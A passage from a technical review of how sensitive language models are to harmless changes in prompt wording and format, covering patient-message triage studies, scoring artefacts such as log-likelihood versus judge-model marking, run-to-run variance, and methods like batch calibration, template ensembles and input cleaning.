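3. The case stays in the analysis for that question only if the two majorities agree. It can stay for one question and drop out for another.
4. The researchers recalculate each model's accuracy on the original versions of the remaining cases, then compare it with the accuracy on the edited versions.

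Without the last step, harder or easier cases could drop out of one side of the comparison. For colourful language and the question about managing at home, the filter kept 164 of 223 cases. The table shows accuracy on the filtered cases before and after two of the edits, and the average change in points over all four edits and all three questions.

| Reader | Manage at home, colourful | Visit, uncertain | Average change |
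|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 91.5% to 91.3% | 94.4% to 95.4% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% to 90.9% | 96.0% to 86.6% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.6% to 85.1% | 87.6% to 83.8% | −3.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.8% to 70.7% | 72.1% to 74.6% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.5% to 67.1% | 93.0% to 73.1% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 67.3% to 66.3% | 83.0% to 61.2% | −14.2 |

Qwen's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 67.1%, which is about 18 fewer correct answers. Without the filter, the paper lists a much larger fall, from 84.4% to 65.6%, but the 84.4% includes exam cases that had no colourful version. On the two sources that did have one, Qwen's original accuracy works out at about 77.5%, so the filter reduced its loss only slightly, from about 11.9 points to 11.4.

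The physicians' steady scores are less informative than they look, because the filter keeps only the cases in which the physicians' majority vote stayed the same, which largely guarantees that their accuracy will too. Before filtering, colourful language lowered their accuracy on managing at home by 4.6 points on the Reddit posts and 8.1 on the cancer questions. Some of that decline comes from the scoring, because a physician's own vote helps decide the correct answer for the original text but not for the edited one. The results support the conclusion that Qwen was more sensitive than the physicians, but not that the physicians were unaffected.

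DeepSeek's losses may have another cause. Its accuracy on the question about visits fell from about 83% to about 61% with each of the four edits, although swapping a patient's gender and adding a few hedges have little in common. This resembles the uniform losses in the group's first study.

*Sense and Sensitivity* also gives a better test of gender, because it groups the gender-swapped cases by the original patient. Most models showed no significant gap between the cases of women and men. MedGemma was less accurate about women's visits, and the gap remained when the texts described those same patients as men. This suggests that the gap came from the cases themselves rather than from the stated gender.

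The studies differ on the direction of the errors. In the first, edits often led models to recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often increased this tendency. The difference may come from the choice of models or the answer format, since only the first study let models write free replies, which another model then interpreted. Nobody can yet predict whether an untidy or emotional message will lead a model to recommend too much care or too little.

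### Changes of meaning that pass the filter

A yes-or-no majority can miss changes in what the physicians recommend. If all three recommend a visit for the original and only two do for the edited version, the case still passes. It also passes if they would send the patient in the original to the emergency department and give the patient in the edited version an appointment next month, because both count as a visit.

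The filter also removes some cases whose meaning did not change. If each physician gives the right answer 80% of the time, two groups of three would reach different majorities on about 19% of cases even if they read identical texts. Many of the removed cases were probably just close calls. The remaining ones are therefore clearer than average, which makes the models' losses on them more worrying.

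In one of two published examples, a patient with stomach pain blames a spicy lunch in the first version of the message, but in the uncertain version only suggests that it could be contributing. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version, but all five models switched from not recommending tests to recommending them. The uncertain version did weaken the patient's own explanation, so the models were responding to a small difference in content, though they gave it too much weight.

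In the other example, a patient under treatment reports a week of pain and difficulty swallowing. In the edited version, the patient reports "some difficulty swallowing" and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and tests, while the physicians still wanted both. A week of painful swallowing needs attention even if "some" makes the symptom sound slightly milder.

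The filter is a reasonable test of whether a perturbation is benign, because a benign perturbation only has to leave the correct answer unchanged. It doesn't establish that two texts mean the same thing. The paper's appendix claims that the remaining losses come from how a case is written and not from any real change in its content, but the limitations section says that an unchanged verdict does not make two texts clinically equivalent.

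No one in this line of work has applied the filter to typos, white space or letter case. Those edits are the least likely to change a patient's meaning, and the evidence that they affect advice still comes from the older models tested in the first study.

### Missing words and misspelled words

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, also examines typing errors and reports a more reassuring result. The study compared typos with homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel") and word removal, each at three levels of severity. It tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model. The models judged the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease and answered questions about clinical notes, but none of these tasks involved treatment advice.

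Across 270 combinations of model, task, edit, severity and measure, performance improved in 38, fell by less than 5% of its original value in 113, and fell by more than half in 15. Removing words lowered performance significantly more than typos or homophones did, and those two did not differ significantly from each other.

The comparison is weak evidence about sensitivity to form, because removing words also removed information. The program deleted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which is the opposite of dropping stop words. One question asked how a drug had affected a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the eyes) and quality of life. The edited version lacked both "icterus" and "life", so a doctor could not answer it properly either.

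Some of the 38 improvements may be due to chance, because any rise counted, however small. In one published example, the expected label for an abstract about gallbladder cancer was "digestive system disease". The model first chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, then switched to the expected label after an edit to words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer". The score rose only because the edit hid the evidence for "neoplasm", which was also medically correct.

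### Advice to members of the public

All these experiments rely on edits by a program or a language model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied real users instead. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice. They describe the chatbots' answers as inaccurate and inconsistent, report that slight rewording sometimes changed the advice, and conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

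It is hard to tell how much of this inconsistency came from harmless rewording, because Bean and colleagues randomised the source of help, not the wording of the questions. Two participants with the same scenario might mention different symptoms, or ask the same question after different earlier messages. Random sampling could also explain some of the differences.

A slight rewording can also matter in medicine. "I have a terrible headache" and "I suddenly have a terrible headache" differ by one word, but a sudden onset can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, so more urgent advice is appropriate for the second person. If the first person's headache also came on suddenly but they didn't mention it, the model's reply should have included a question about how it started.

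A fairer test would take pairs of messages that people wrote about the same scenario, have clinicians judge whether both contain the same relevant facts, and send each message to the model many times. If the model's advice still differed between two messages with the same facts, the difference would count as sensitivity to wording. The other pairs would show how often patients leave out a fact that the model needs, which is just as useful for a hospital to know.

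## How much of the measured sensitivity is an artefact

When accuracy falls after a seemingly harmless edit, the model can look more sensitive to wording than it is. The marking program may have missed a correct reply, or the edit may have changed the meaning of the question. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt from one run to the next.

### Twelve templates and a judge model

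In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the main case for attributing measured sensitivity to the way answers are marked. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates for three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of reply, but not the question or the options. Three benchmarks with open answers had their own sets of 12: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

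The researchers scored the models in two ways. The first was the conventional method for each task, which was log-likelihood scoring for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA and a program that compares mathematical expressions for MATH. SimpleQA had no conventional method. In the second, the model wrote a reply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the question and the correct answer, judged whether the reply matched.

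Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this can't be right, because twelve scores that span 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The true range was probably closer to 2 points.

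The order of the models also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open-weight | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open-weight | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open-weight | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions. Marking therefore needs to recognise a correct answer in any form, but a language model does not have to do it. On GPQA, the order of the models still changed a good deal under the judge. The average correlation was 0.50, whereas swapping two neighbours among four models gives 0.80.

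The scoring method also matters for older models. For Llama 2 7B, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Log-likelihood scoring may therefore have inflated some of the large spreads that Sclar and colleagues found for Llama 2, although they also found large spreads when the models wrote their answers and a program marked them.

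### The variation left after people mark the answers

To check the judge, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, but less so on NarrativeQA. Hua and colleagues conclude from the students' marks that templates have little effect on whether an answer is correct.

The marks support a weaker conclusion. Only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates, and on GPQA only 52% did. These figures look worse than what one user would experience, because every question had 12 chances to produce a different result. Fleiss' kappa, which the researchers also report, gives a fairer picture. For results that are either right or wrong, it converts directly into the brittleness score used in Brittlebench:

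brittleness score = (1 − kappa) × (n − 1) / n

Here n is the number of versions. With 12 templates and a kappa of 0.77, Gemma 2's score on ARC-Challenge is about 0.22. Its scores across the six benchmarks range from 0.19 to 0.30, compared with about 0.5 for most open-weight models in Brittlebench. The two experiments used different models and edits, so better marking may explain only part of the gap. But scores of 0.2 or 0.3 are too large for the whole effect to be an artefact. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the score means that two random templates would give different results on about 4% of the questions.

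The templates also left the questions intact. The experiment is strong evidence about prompt formats, but it does not show how a judge would change the losses from typos or missing stop words.

### Options the model was not about to write

Log-likelihood scoring can go wrong because it looks only at the options on the evaluator's list. It often rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

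score of an option = P(option) / sum of P over all listed options

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.0003 and "B" 0.0001, "A" scores 0.75, even though the model would almost certainly write something else. In five of Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates, the prompt asks for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A scorer that looks for the letter at the start of the answer would be comparing very unlikely continuations, which could explain why Gemma 2 sometimes scored no better than chance.

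*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers, who had seen only a short note about the passage, would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of almost 1, and the five numbers together about 5 in a trillion. The scorer still returned a forecast, even though the model was about to answer the quoted question first.

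These forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right, with an average AUC of 0.49 across three Qwen3 models. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next, the AUC rose to 0.62.

A missing space had a similar effect in Mistral. When the prompt template left out the space, an answer letter was the most probable next token on 47% of the items. When the researchers added it, the figure fell to 2%. Some of the sensitivity to separators may therefore arise because the separator changes what the model is about to write, and so changes what the scorer measures.

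Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the first tokens of all the options. A total below one half is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the scores are useless. In a separate test, models judged their own answers to trivia questions, and "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million. Comparing the probabilities of those two words still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUC 0.86).

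### Whether written answers solve the problem

Written answers avoid this problem, but they don't always give a higher or steadier score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that log-likelihood scoring lowered accuracy on every multiple-choice benchmark it covered. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found large differences in both directions on a set of cybersecurity questions. Gemma 4 led Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% with log-likelihood scoring, but trailed it by 45.7% to 85.9% with written answers.

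Brittlebench also shows that the sensitivity can persist when models write out their answers. Its largest loss grew when Romanou and colleagues let the open-weight models do so. A program still had to find the answer letter in what they wrote, so a judge might have recovered some of the lost points.

Judge models are themselves sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), written partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, gave 25 judge models 880 items from four tasks, such as deciding whether a statement is true or rating a summary from 1 to 5. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, and each judge answered both versions twice. On all four tasks, rewording the instruction changed verdicts more often than repeating it did. The effect was largest for the ratings, about three times as large as on the next most affected task.

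*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini reached the same majority verdict under two instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 7 of 10. But ten questions is a very small sample, and one of the instructions also asked for step-by-step evaluation, so the two differed in more than wording.

These results do not refute Hua and colleagues. Their judge was given the correct answer, which makes judging easier, and it used the same instruction for every template within a benchmark. A poorly worded instruction could raise or lower all the scores, but it would not easily hide differences between templates. Switching the judge to GPT-4o mini hardly changed most of the results on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own replies and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

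*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how often chatbots recommend particular brands, summarises the dispute sensibly: a change of wording can alter the form of a correct answer, its content, or both. Researchers can tell which has happened only by marking the replies in a way that ignores their form.

### Two baselines for Claude Opus 4.5

Brittlebench contains an unexplained difference in scores that may come from how answers were marked. In the main results, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 78.64% of the unedited questions correctly. In a separate analysis of whether reasoning helps, the same model without reasoning scored 92.00% on unedited questions.

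The reasoning analysis left out every question for which the program failed to extract an answer. If the main results counted those answers as wrong, and the analyses were otherwise the same, extraction failures on about 14.5% of the questions would explain the whole gap, because 78.64 is 85.5% of 92.00. But the main figure gives each of the six benchmarks equal weight, whereas the reasoning analysis pools all the questions, so large benchmarks count for more. The program may also have failed more often on hard questions, in which case leaving them out would raise accuracy even if Claude had got them wrong.

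The question matters because the main results and the reasoning analysis also show different losses. In the main results, typos, missing stop words and runs of spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. In the reasoning analysis, which apparently used the same three edits, the loss without reasoning was 2.8 points. Failed extraction could account for the difference if the edits made it more common. Suppose the program fails to extract an answer for 14% of the original questions and 17% of the edited ones, and Claude gets 92% of the rest right in both cases. Measured accuracy would then fall by 2.8 points, although Claude did equally well on the questions where the program could extract an answer.

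Leaving out unreadable replies only partly solves the problem, because an edit that makes a model ramble or refuse to answer causes trouble for users as well as for automatic marking. Evaluators could avoid the ambiguity by counting right, wrong and unreadable answers separately for each version and having a person read some of the unreadable ones.

### Whether the edited question still has the same answer

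Even with perfect marking, a test can overstate sensitivity if an edit changes the question's meaning. Brittlebench and the *perturber* catalogue both checked for this, with very different results. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of Brittlebench's edited questions passed, while Tran reports an average of 0.74 for the catalogue's word-level edits.

The two checks used different criteria. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 was used to check whether each edited question was still answerable and had the same answer. It rejected five of 2,400 questions with the four riskiest edits (typos, missing stop words, merged words and split words). In *perturber*, Llama 3.3 70B was used to check whether the original and edited texts had the same meaning. An edit that changes a question's tone but not its answer can easily pass the first check and fail the second.

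The edits also differed, because *Perturber*'s word-level group includes synonyms and confusable words, which are more likely to change the meaning than a stray space. The same judge gave formatting changes and padding a perfect score and deliberate changes to the content only 0.15, so it could clearly tell these kinds of edit apart. But all these figures come from only six source texts, and the judge made mistakes, such as accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". The 0.74 is therefore not an estimate of how often word-level edits preserve meaning in real questions.

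The five questions that failed in Brittlebench show how small edits can damage a question's meaning. Splitting "greater than" can damage a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear. "What is 40% of 250?" becomes "What 40% 250?", and the reader has to guess that the two numbers should be multiplied. Deleting "to" can even produce a clear question with a different answer. If a room is at 15 degrees and the temperature "rose to 20", it is now 20 degrees, but if the temperature "rose 20", it is 35.

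The judge may have missed some such failures. Three experts labelled a smaller sample of 840 questions with the same four edits, and the judge agreed with their labels 94% of the time. If the judge accepted almost every question in this sample, as it did in the others, the experts must have rejected about 6% of these questions. That would not follow if the sample included some deliberately bad edits, as the paper's separate check of paraphrases did.

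Damage to 0.2% of the questions could explain almost none of the accuracy drop, but if 6% were damaged and Claude could only guess the answers to those, its accuracy would fall by about 3 points, which is most of the 4.6 it lost without stop words. The clinician filter used for patient messages deals with such damage more directly, by removing each case on which the physicians' verdict changes.

### A right answer 70% of the time

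Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording. An evaluator who asks two versions of the question once each will get one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and may conclude that the model is sensitive to wording.

Brittlebench makes the same mistake in its two-part calculation. It attributes all the variation within a question to the prompt, and here that variation is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. With 16 versions, each run once, the measured prompt variance would average 0.197, slightly less than 0.21 because the question's average is calculated from the same 16 results. If every question in a benchmark were like this one, the brittleness score would be about 0.94, even though wording had no effect.

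Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two. Let r be the chance that the model answers a particular version correctly, p the average of r over all versions of that question, and m the average over all questions. As before, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The distance between one result and the overall average now has three parts:

Y − m = (p − m) + (r − p) + (Y − r)

Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, as in the two-part version, and leaves

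total variance = average of (p − m)² + average of (r − p)² + average of r × (1 − r)

There are three kinds of variance: between questions, between wordings and between runs. The table shows the variance between wordings and between runs for two questions, each with two wordings that the evaluator uses equally often.

| Question | Chance correct, version 1 | Chance correct, version 2 | Wording variance | Run variance |
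|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Both questions have the same average accuracy and the same combined variance of 0.21, but only question B is sensitive to wording.

An evaluator has to estimate r from a limited number of runs, and chance alone will make the estimates differ between versions. With ten runs of each version of question A, chance adds 0.021 (0.21 / 10) to the apparent wording variance, and the evaluator should subtract this amount. Estimating the correction requires at least two runs per version.

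The same reasoning applies to *JudgeSense*. If a judge says "yes" with probability p under one instruction and q under the other, rewording is expected to reduce agreement by (p − q)² beyond the judge's normal inconsistency. A complete reversal gives 1, but a shift from 0.7 to 0.5 gives only 0.04, so a very inconsistent judge can seem almost unaffected by rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this in a trial they discarded, where a wrong setting made the judge so inconsistent that the effect of wording disappeared. They therefore do not interpret the result for any judge whose answers to the same prompt agree less than 90% of the time.

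### Run-to-run variation at temperature zero

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to avoid random variation, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. The output may still differ between runs, because computers that process many requests together can round the same calculation slightly differently. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software chooses.

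Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero. Their appendix derives the same three-part formula, but they ran each version only once, so they had to assume the run variance was negligible. They acknowledge they can't check this assumption, especially for commercial models, and describe their prompt variance as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

There is little evidence on whether the assumption holds. The first study of patient messages does not resolve this, because it reports conflicting rates of zero and 24% for unedited messages.

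Results have varied substantially between repeated runs in other experiments, though these don't establish how much variation remains at temperature zero. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in scores on a programming benchmark, depending on the model. Variation between runs on the same problem accounted for the remaining 5% to 41%.

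*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeated runs, but that figure compares the overall scores of complete runs, so it leaves out changes on individual questions that cancel out. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for how each system performs on each question, and much of that is presumably chance variation on individual questions.

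Repeated runs can also show that chance is not the cause of a difference. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from the same table of results. With some models, two similar prompts produced lists that hardly overlapped, even though each prompt gave stable lists when repeated. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the different lists may have been a reasonable response to different requests.

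*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more questions, wordings and runs reduces the variation from each of them, but has no effect on an error that comes from the scoring method. An evaluator could run every prompt a hundred times and still miss the same correct answers.

### Changed answers behind a steady average

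Accuracy can also make a model look less sensitive than it is, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. When Tran swapped easily confused words, about 50 answers per model changed, but average accuracy fell by only 0.85 percentage points, or about ten of the 1,172 questions. If every change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, a typical model lost about 30 right answers and gained about 20.

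One question was which of four things is not a form of precipitation. The model correctly chose wind, but when "of" became "off", it chose snow. The edit does not change the question for a human reader, and a separate judge model rated the two versions as equivalent. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the change, because Tran used log-likelihood scoring, which involves no random choice of tokens. The scoring method could still have exaggerated the number of changed answers, and Tran has not yet published a comparison with written answers.

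## Methods for reducing the sensitivity, compared

Scoring answers more accurately removes false signs of sensitivity, but it doesn't help a user whose answer really changes. To prevent such changes, developers can clean the prompt, train the model on varied prompts, correct its probabilities or combine its answers to several versions of a question. Most of these methods take more work or computation than naming the delimiter in the prompt, and each works better against some perturbations than others.

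### Five methods on the same tasks

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, selected largely by Sclar and colleagues' criteria, and varied the separators, spaces, capitals and option numbering. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples.

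| Method | Procedure | Model calls per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtract each label's average score over a batch | 1 | Probabilities |
| Template ensemble | Average the label probabilities over several formats | 5 | Probabilities |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalise labels whose probability is unstable | about 5 | Probabilities |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Train on the same examples in several formats | 1, after training | Parameters |
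| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalise different predictions for two formats | 1, after training | Parameters |

Batch calibration improved accuracy and reduced sensitivity to the format. Template ensembles reduced sensitivity but lowered accuracy, while fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy without reducing sensitivity. Adding the consistency penalty to fine-tuning lowered accuracy and increased the spread for every model. The paper shows these comparisons in charts, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

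Sensitivity-aware decoding runs the model on several damaged copies of the prompt, in which random tokens replace 15% of the original ones. It then scores each label as

0.7 × P(label) − 0.3 × s

where s is the variance of the label's probability across the copies. The variance of five probabilities can't be much above 0.25, so the penalty can reverse a choice only when two labels are within about 0.1 of each other. Random tokens also destroy words, which makes them a poor guide to the effect of a new separator. In a poster on the same work, Seleznyov and colleagues recommend batch calibration for a uniform improvement and draw no conclusion about sensitivity-aware decoding.

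### Batch calibration

A prompt format can make a model favour one label on every question. Batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Batch Calibration*, estimates this preference from the questions themselves and removes it. For each label y, the version that Seleznyov and colleagues tested computes

corrected score = log P(y | question) − average of log P(y | question) over the batch

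and chooses the label with the highest corrected score. The batch doesn't need to include the right answers.

Suppose a model must decide whether each of four patients needs a blood test, and the format biases it towards "yes". The average log probability is −0.299 for "yes" and −1.508 for "no".

| Patient | P(yes) | P(no) | Corrected "yes" | Corrected "no" | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
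| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.79 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.10 | yes |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.30 | no |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.21 | 0.59 | no |

Without the correction, the model answers "yes" four times. If a different separator widened the gap between the two log probabilities by 1 for every patient, the average gap would also widen by 1, and the corrected answers would stay the same. Batch calibration therefore removes any shift that is equal across the batch, but not one that differs between questions, such as the effect of a typing error in one patient's message.

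The correction also can't distinguish a biased model from a batch in which one label really is more common. If all four patients needed a blood test, the correction would turn two right answers into wrong ones. Seleznyov and colleagues found that uneven labels greatly weakened the method, and recommend using information about how common each label is. One way is to add the logarithm of each label's expected share to its corrected score. If a hospital expects 60% of patients to need the test, patient C's answer changes back to "yes". But the expected share will be wrong if the hospital starts seeing a different mix of patients.

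An older form of calibration estimates the model's preference by replacing the question with "N/A". Zhou and colleagues show how this can fail when the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, so the model leans towards "yes" for a reason that has nothing to do with the format. Using real questions avoids this problem. For a service that receives questions gradually, they propose a running average:

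new average = n/(n + 1) × old average + 1/(n + 1) × average of the latest batch

Here n is the number of batches so far. The calculation requires almost no extra compute, but the first few patients would receive answers corrected by an unreliable average. The method also needs a fixed set of labels, so it can't correct free-text advice.

### Averaging over templates

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, proposed template ensembles after testing 21 models on four classification tasks. They first looked for parts of templates that evaluators could simply avoid, but found none, and some combinations of poor parts made an excellent template. Like Sclar and colleagues, they also found that the best template often differed between models. Their remedy is to put each question to the model in N formats and choose the label with the highest average probability:

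score(y) = (1/N) × sum over the formats of P(y | question in that format)

Voronov and colleagues report that ensembling over templates raised average accuracy, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy. Their different baselines may explain part of the disagreement, because Voronov and colleagues compared ensembles with the mean over templates, while Seleznyov and colleagues used the median. Suppose five formats score 80%, 80%, 78%, 76% and 26%. Their mean is 68% and their median is 78%, so an ensemble that scores 74% beats the mean but not the median.

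One bad format can also make averaging choose the wrong label. If four formats give the right label a probability of 0.60 and the fifth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.48, so with two labels the wrong one has the higher average. A majority vote would choose the right label by four to one. Voting also works with commercial services that return only text, so Seleznyov and colleagues tested it on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, using ten of the 52 tasks.

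| Model | Accuracy, single format | Spread, single format | Accuracy, vote | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | not tested | not tested |

Voting narrowed the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. But the average spread was already small for both large models, so voting reduced it by less than 2 points at five times the cost. Voting makes more sense for the particular tasks where the spread still reached 8 to 10 points. The table also shows that a low spread doesn't guarantee high accuracy. GPT-4.1's spread was a sixth of Qwen's, but its accuracy was only about 2 points higher.

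### Training on varied formats

Fine-tuning puts the cost at the start. Seleznyov and colleagues took up to 1,000 examples per task, added copies in other formats and trained each model for one pass through the data. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In the version with a consistency penalty, each training example appears in two formats, and the quantity that training reduces is

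error on format 1 + error on format 2 + β × divergence

The divergence measures how far apart the model's two sets of answer probabilities are and is zero when they match. β sets its weight.

Training on varied formats did little for robustness here, much as in Su and colleagues' small test with delimiters. A later experiment had more success with larger changes to the prompt. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, each with several templates. They tested the models on 11 datasets from kinds of task absent from training. The templates differed in wording and structure as well as layout.

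Another simple method worked best for the small models. It used only one template in each training batch but varied the template between batches. Compared with training on a single template throughout, this raised Llama 3.2 1B's score with its worst test template from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. The scores measure word overlap with the expected reply, where 1 is perfect. Putting every template of an example into the same batch narrowed the spread of scores across templates, mainly by lowering the best scores.

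Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute this to interference between templates. For 57% to 64% of the parameters, training on some templates would increase the value and training on others would decrease it, so the updates partly cancelled when one batch contained all the templates. That may not be the full explanation, because opposite updates in successive batches can also cancel. A batch filled with versions of the same example also contains fewer different examples, which could slow learning on its own.

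The consistency penalty again added little. It made the Llama models' predictions more alike across templates on data similar to the training data, but not on the new tasks. Another method, CoIN, trains the model to form similar internal representations of equivalent prompts and distinct ones of different prompts. It succeeded when the representation included the answer, but had almost no effect when it included only the prompt, which is all a model has when a user asks a question.

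Even after the best training, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. Some of that gap may come from scoring by word overlap, which penalises correct replies that use different words. For Llama 3.1 8B, several methods significantly lowered performance on the worst template. Training on varied prompts is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who is already fine-tuning a small model, but it may not help with templates the model was not trained on.

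### Chain of thought

Letting a model reason before it answers requires no training and works with any service, although the extra tokens cost money. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, dropped stop words and repeated spaces.

| Condition | Original questions | Edited questions | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
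| Chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

The difference of 0.41 points was statistically significant, but it is only about 15% of the original drop. (The paper gives 17%, which is its share of the smaller drop.)

Reasoning helps little here because it starts from the model's own reading of the question. Suppose a model takes "warfrain" for some drug other than warfarin. The first line of its reasoning will name the wrong drug, and even careful later steps will carry the mistake forward. Romanou and colleagues looked for such damage by having GPT-5 rate the reasoning from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged about 89 for the original questions and fell by 2 to 3 points after the edits. Correct answers tended to follow higher-rated reasoning. They conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the edit leaves the reasoning intact.

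The link between ratings and accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5 had the correct answer when it rated each chain. The researchers removed the final answer from each chain and told GPT-5 to ignore whether that answer was right, but reasoning that leads to the wrong option is easy to recognise. The fall in ratings after an edit is harder to explain this way, but that fall was small.

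Shuffling premises, by contrast, leaves all the facts readable, and a model can write them out in a useful order. This is why GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of Jiang and Zhai's shuffled queue problems when it reasoned at length. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. In *FLUKE* (2025), which tests many kinds of edit, reasoning models were steadier than ordinary ones at arithmetic and sentiment analysis, no steadier at following detailed instructions, and less steady at finding names in a text.

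### Cleaning the input

If reasoning can't repair a misread question, an alternative is to correct the text first. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* with Llama 3 8B and the older, smaller Flan-T5 Large. The model received a damaged instruction, examples of corrections and a request to restore the original. In a repeated version, it corrected its own output until nothing changed, up to five times. It then used the corrected instruction to classify texts.

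The researchers measured the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

loss = 1 − (accuracy with damaged instruction / accuracy with clean instruction)

| Method | Loss with misspellings | Loss with replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Self-cleaning, once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Self-cleaning, repeated | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Cleaning by a fine-tuned model, repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Vote over several cleaned versions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
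| Training to align internal representations | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Self-cleaning removed about four fifths of the loss from misspellings, and a single pass was almost as good as several. Replaced words were harder to repair because a phrase like "estimating the emotion" is readable English, with no sign that the original was "evaluate the sentiment". Fine-tuning helped with replaced words, but some of its training pairs came from the same library as the test instructions, which may have given it an advantage.

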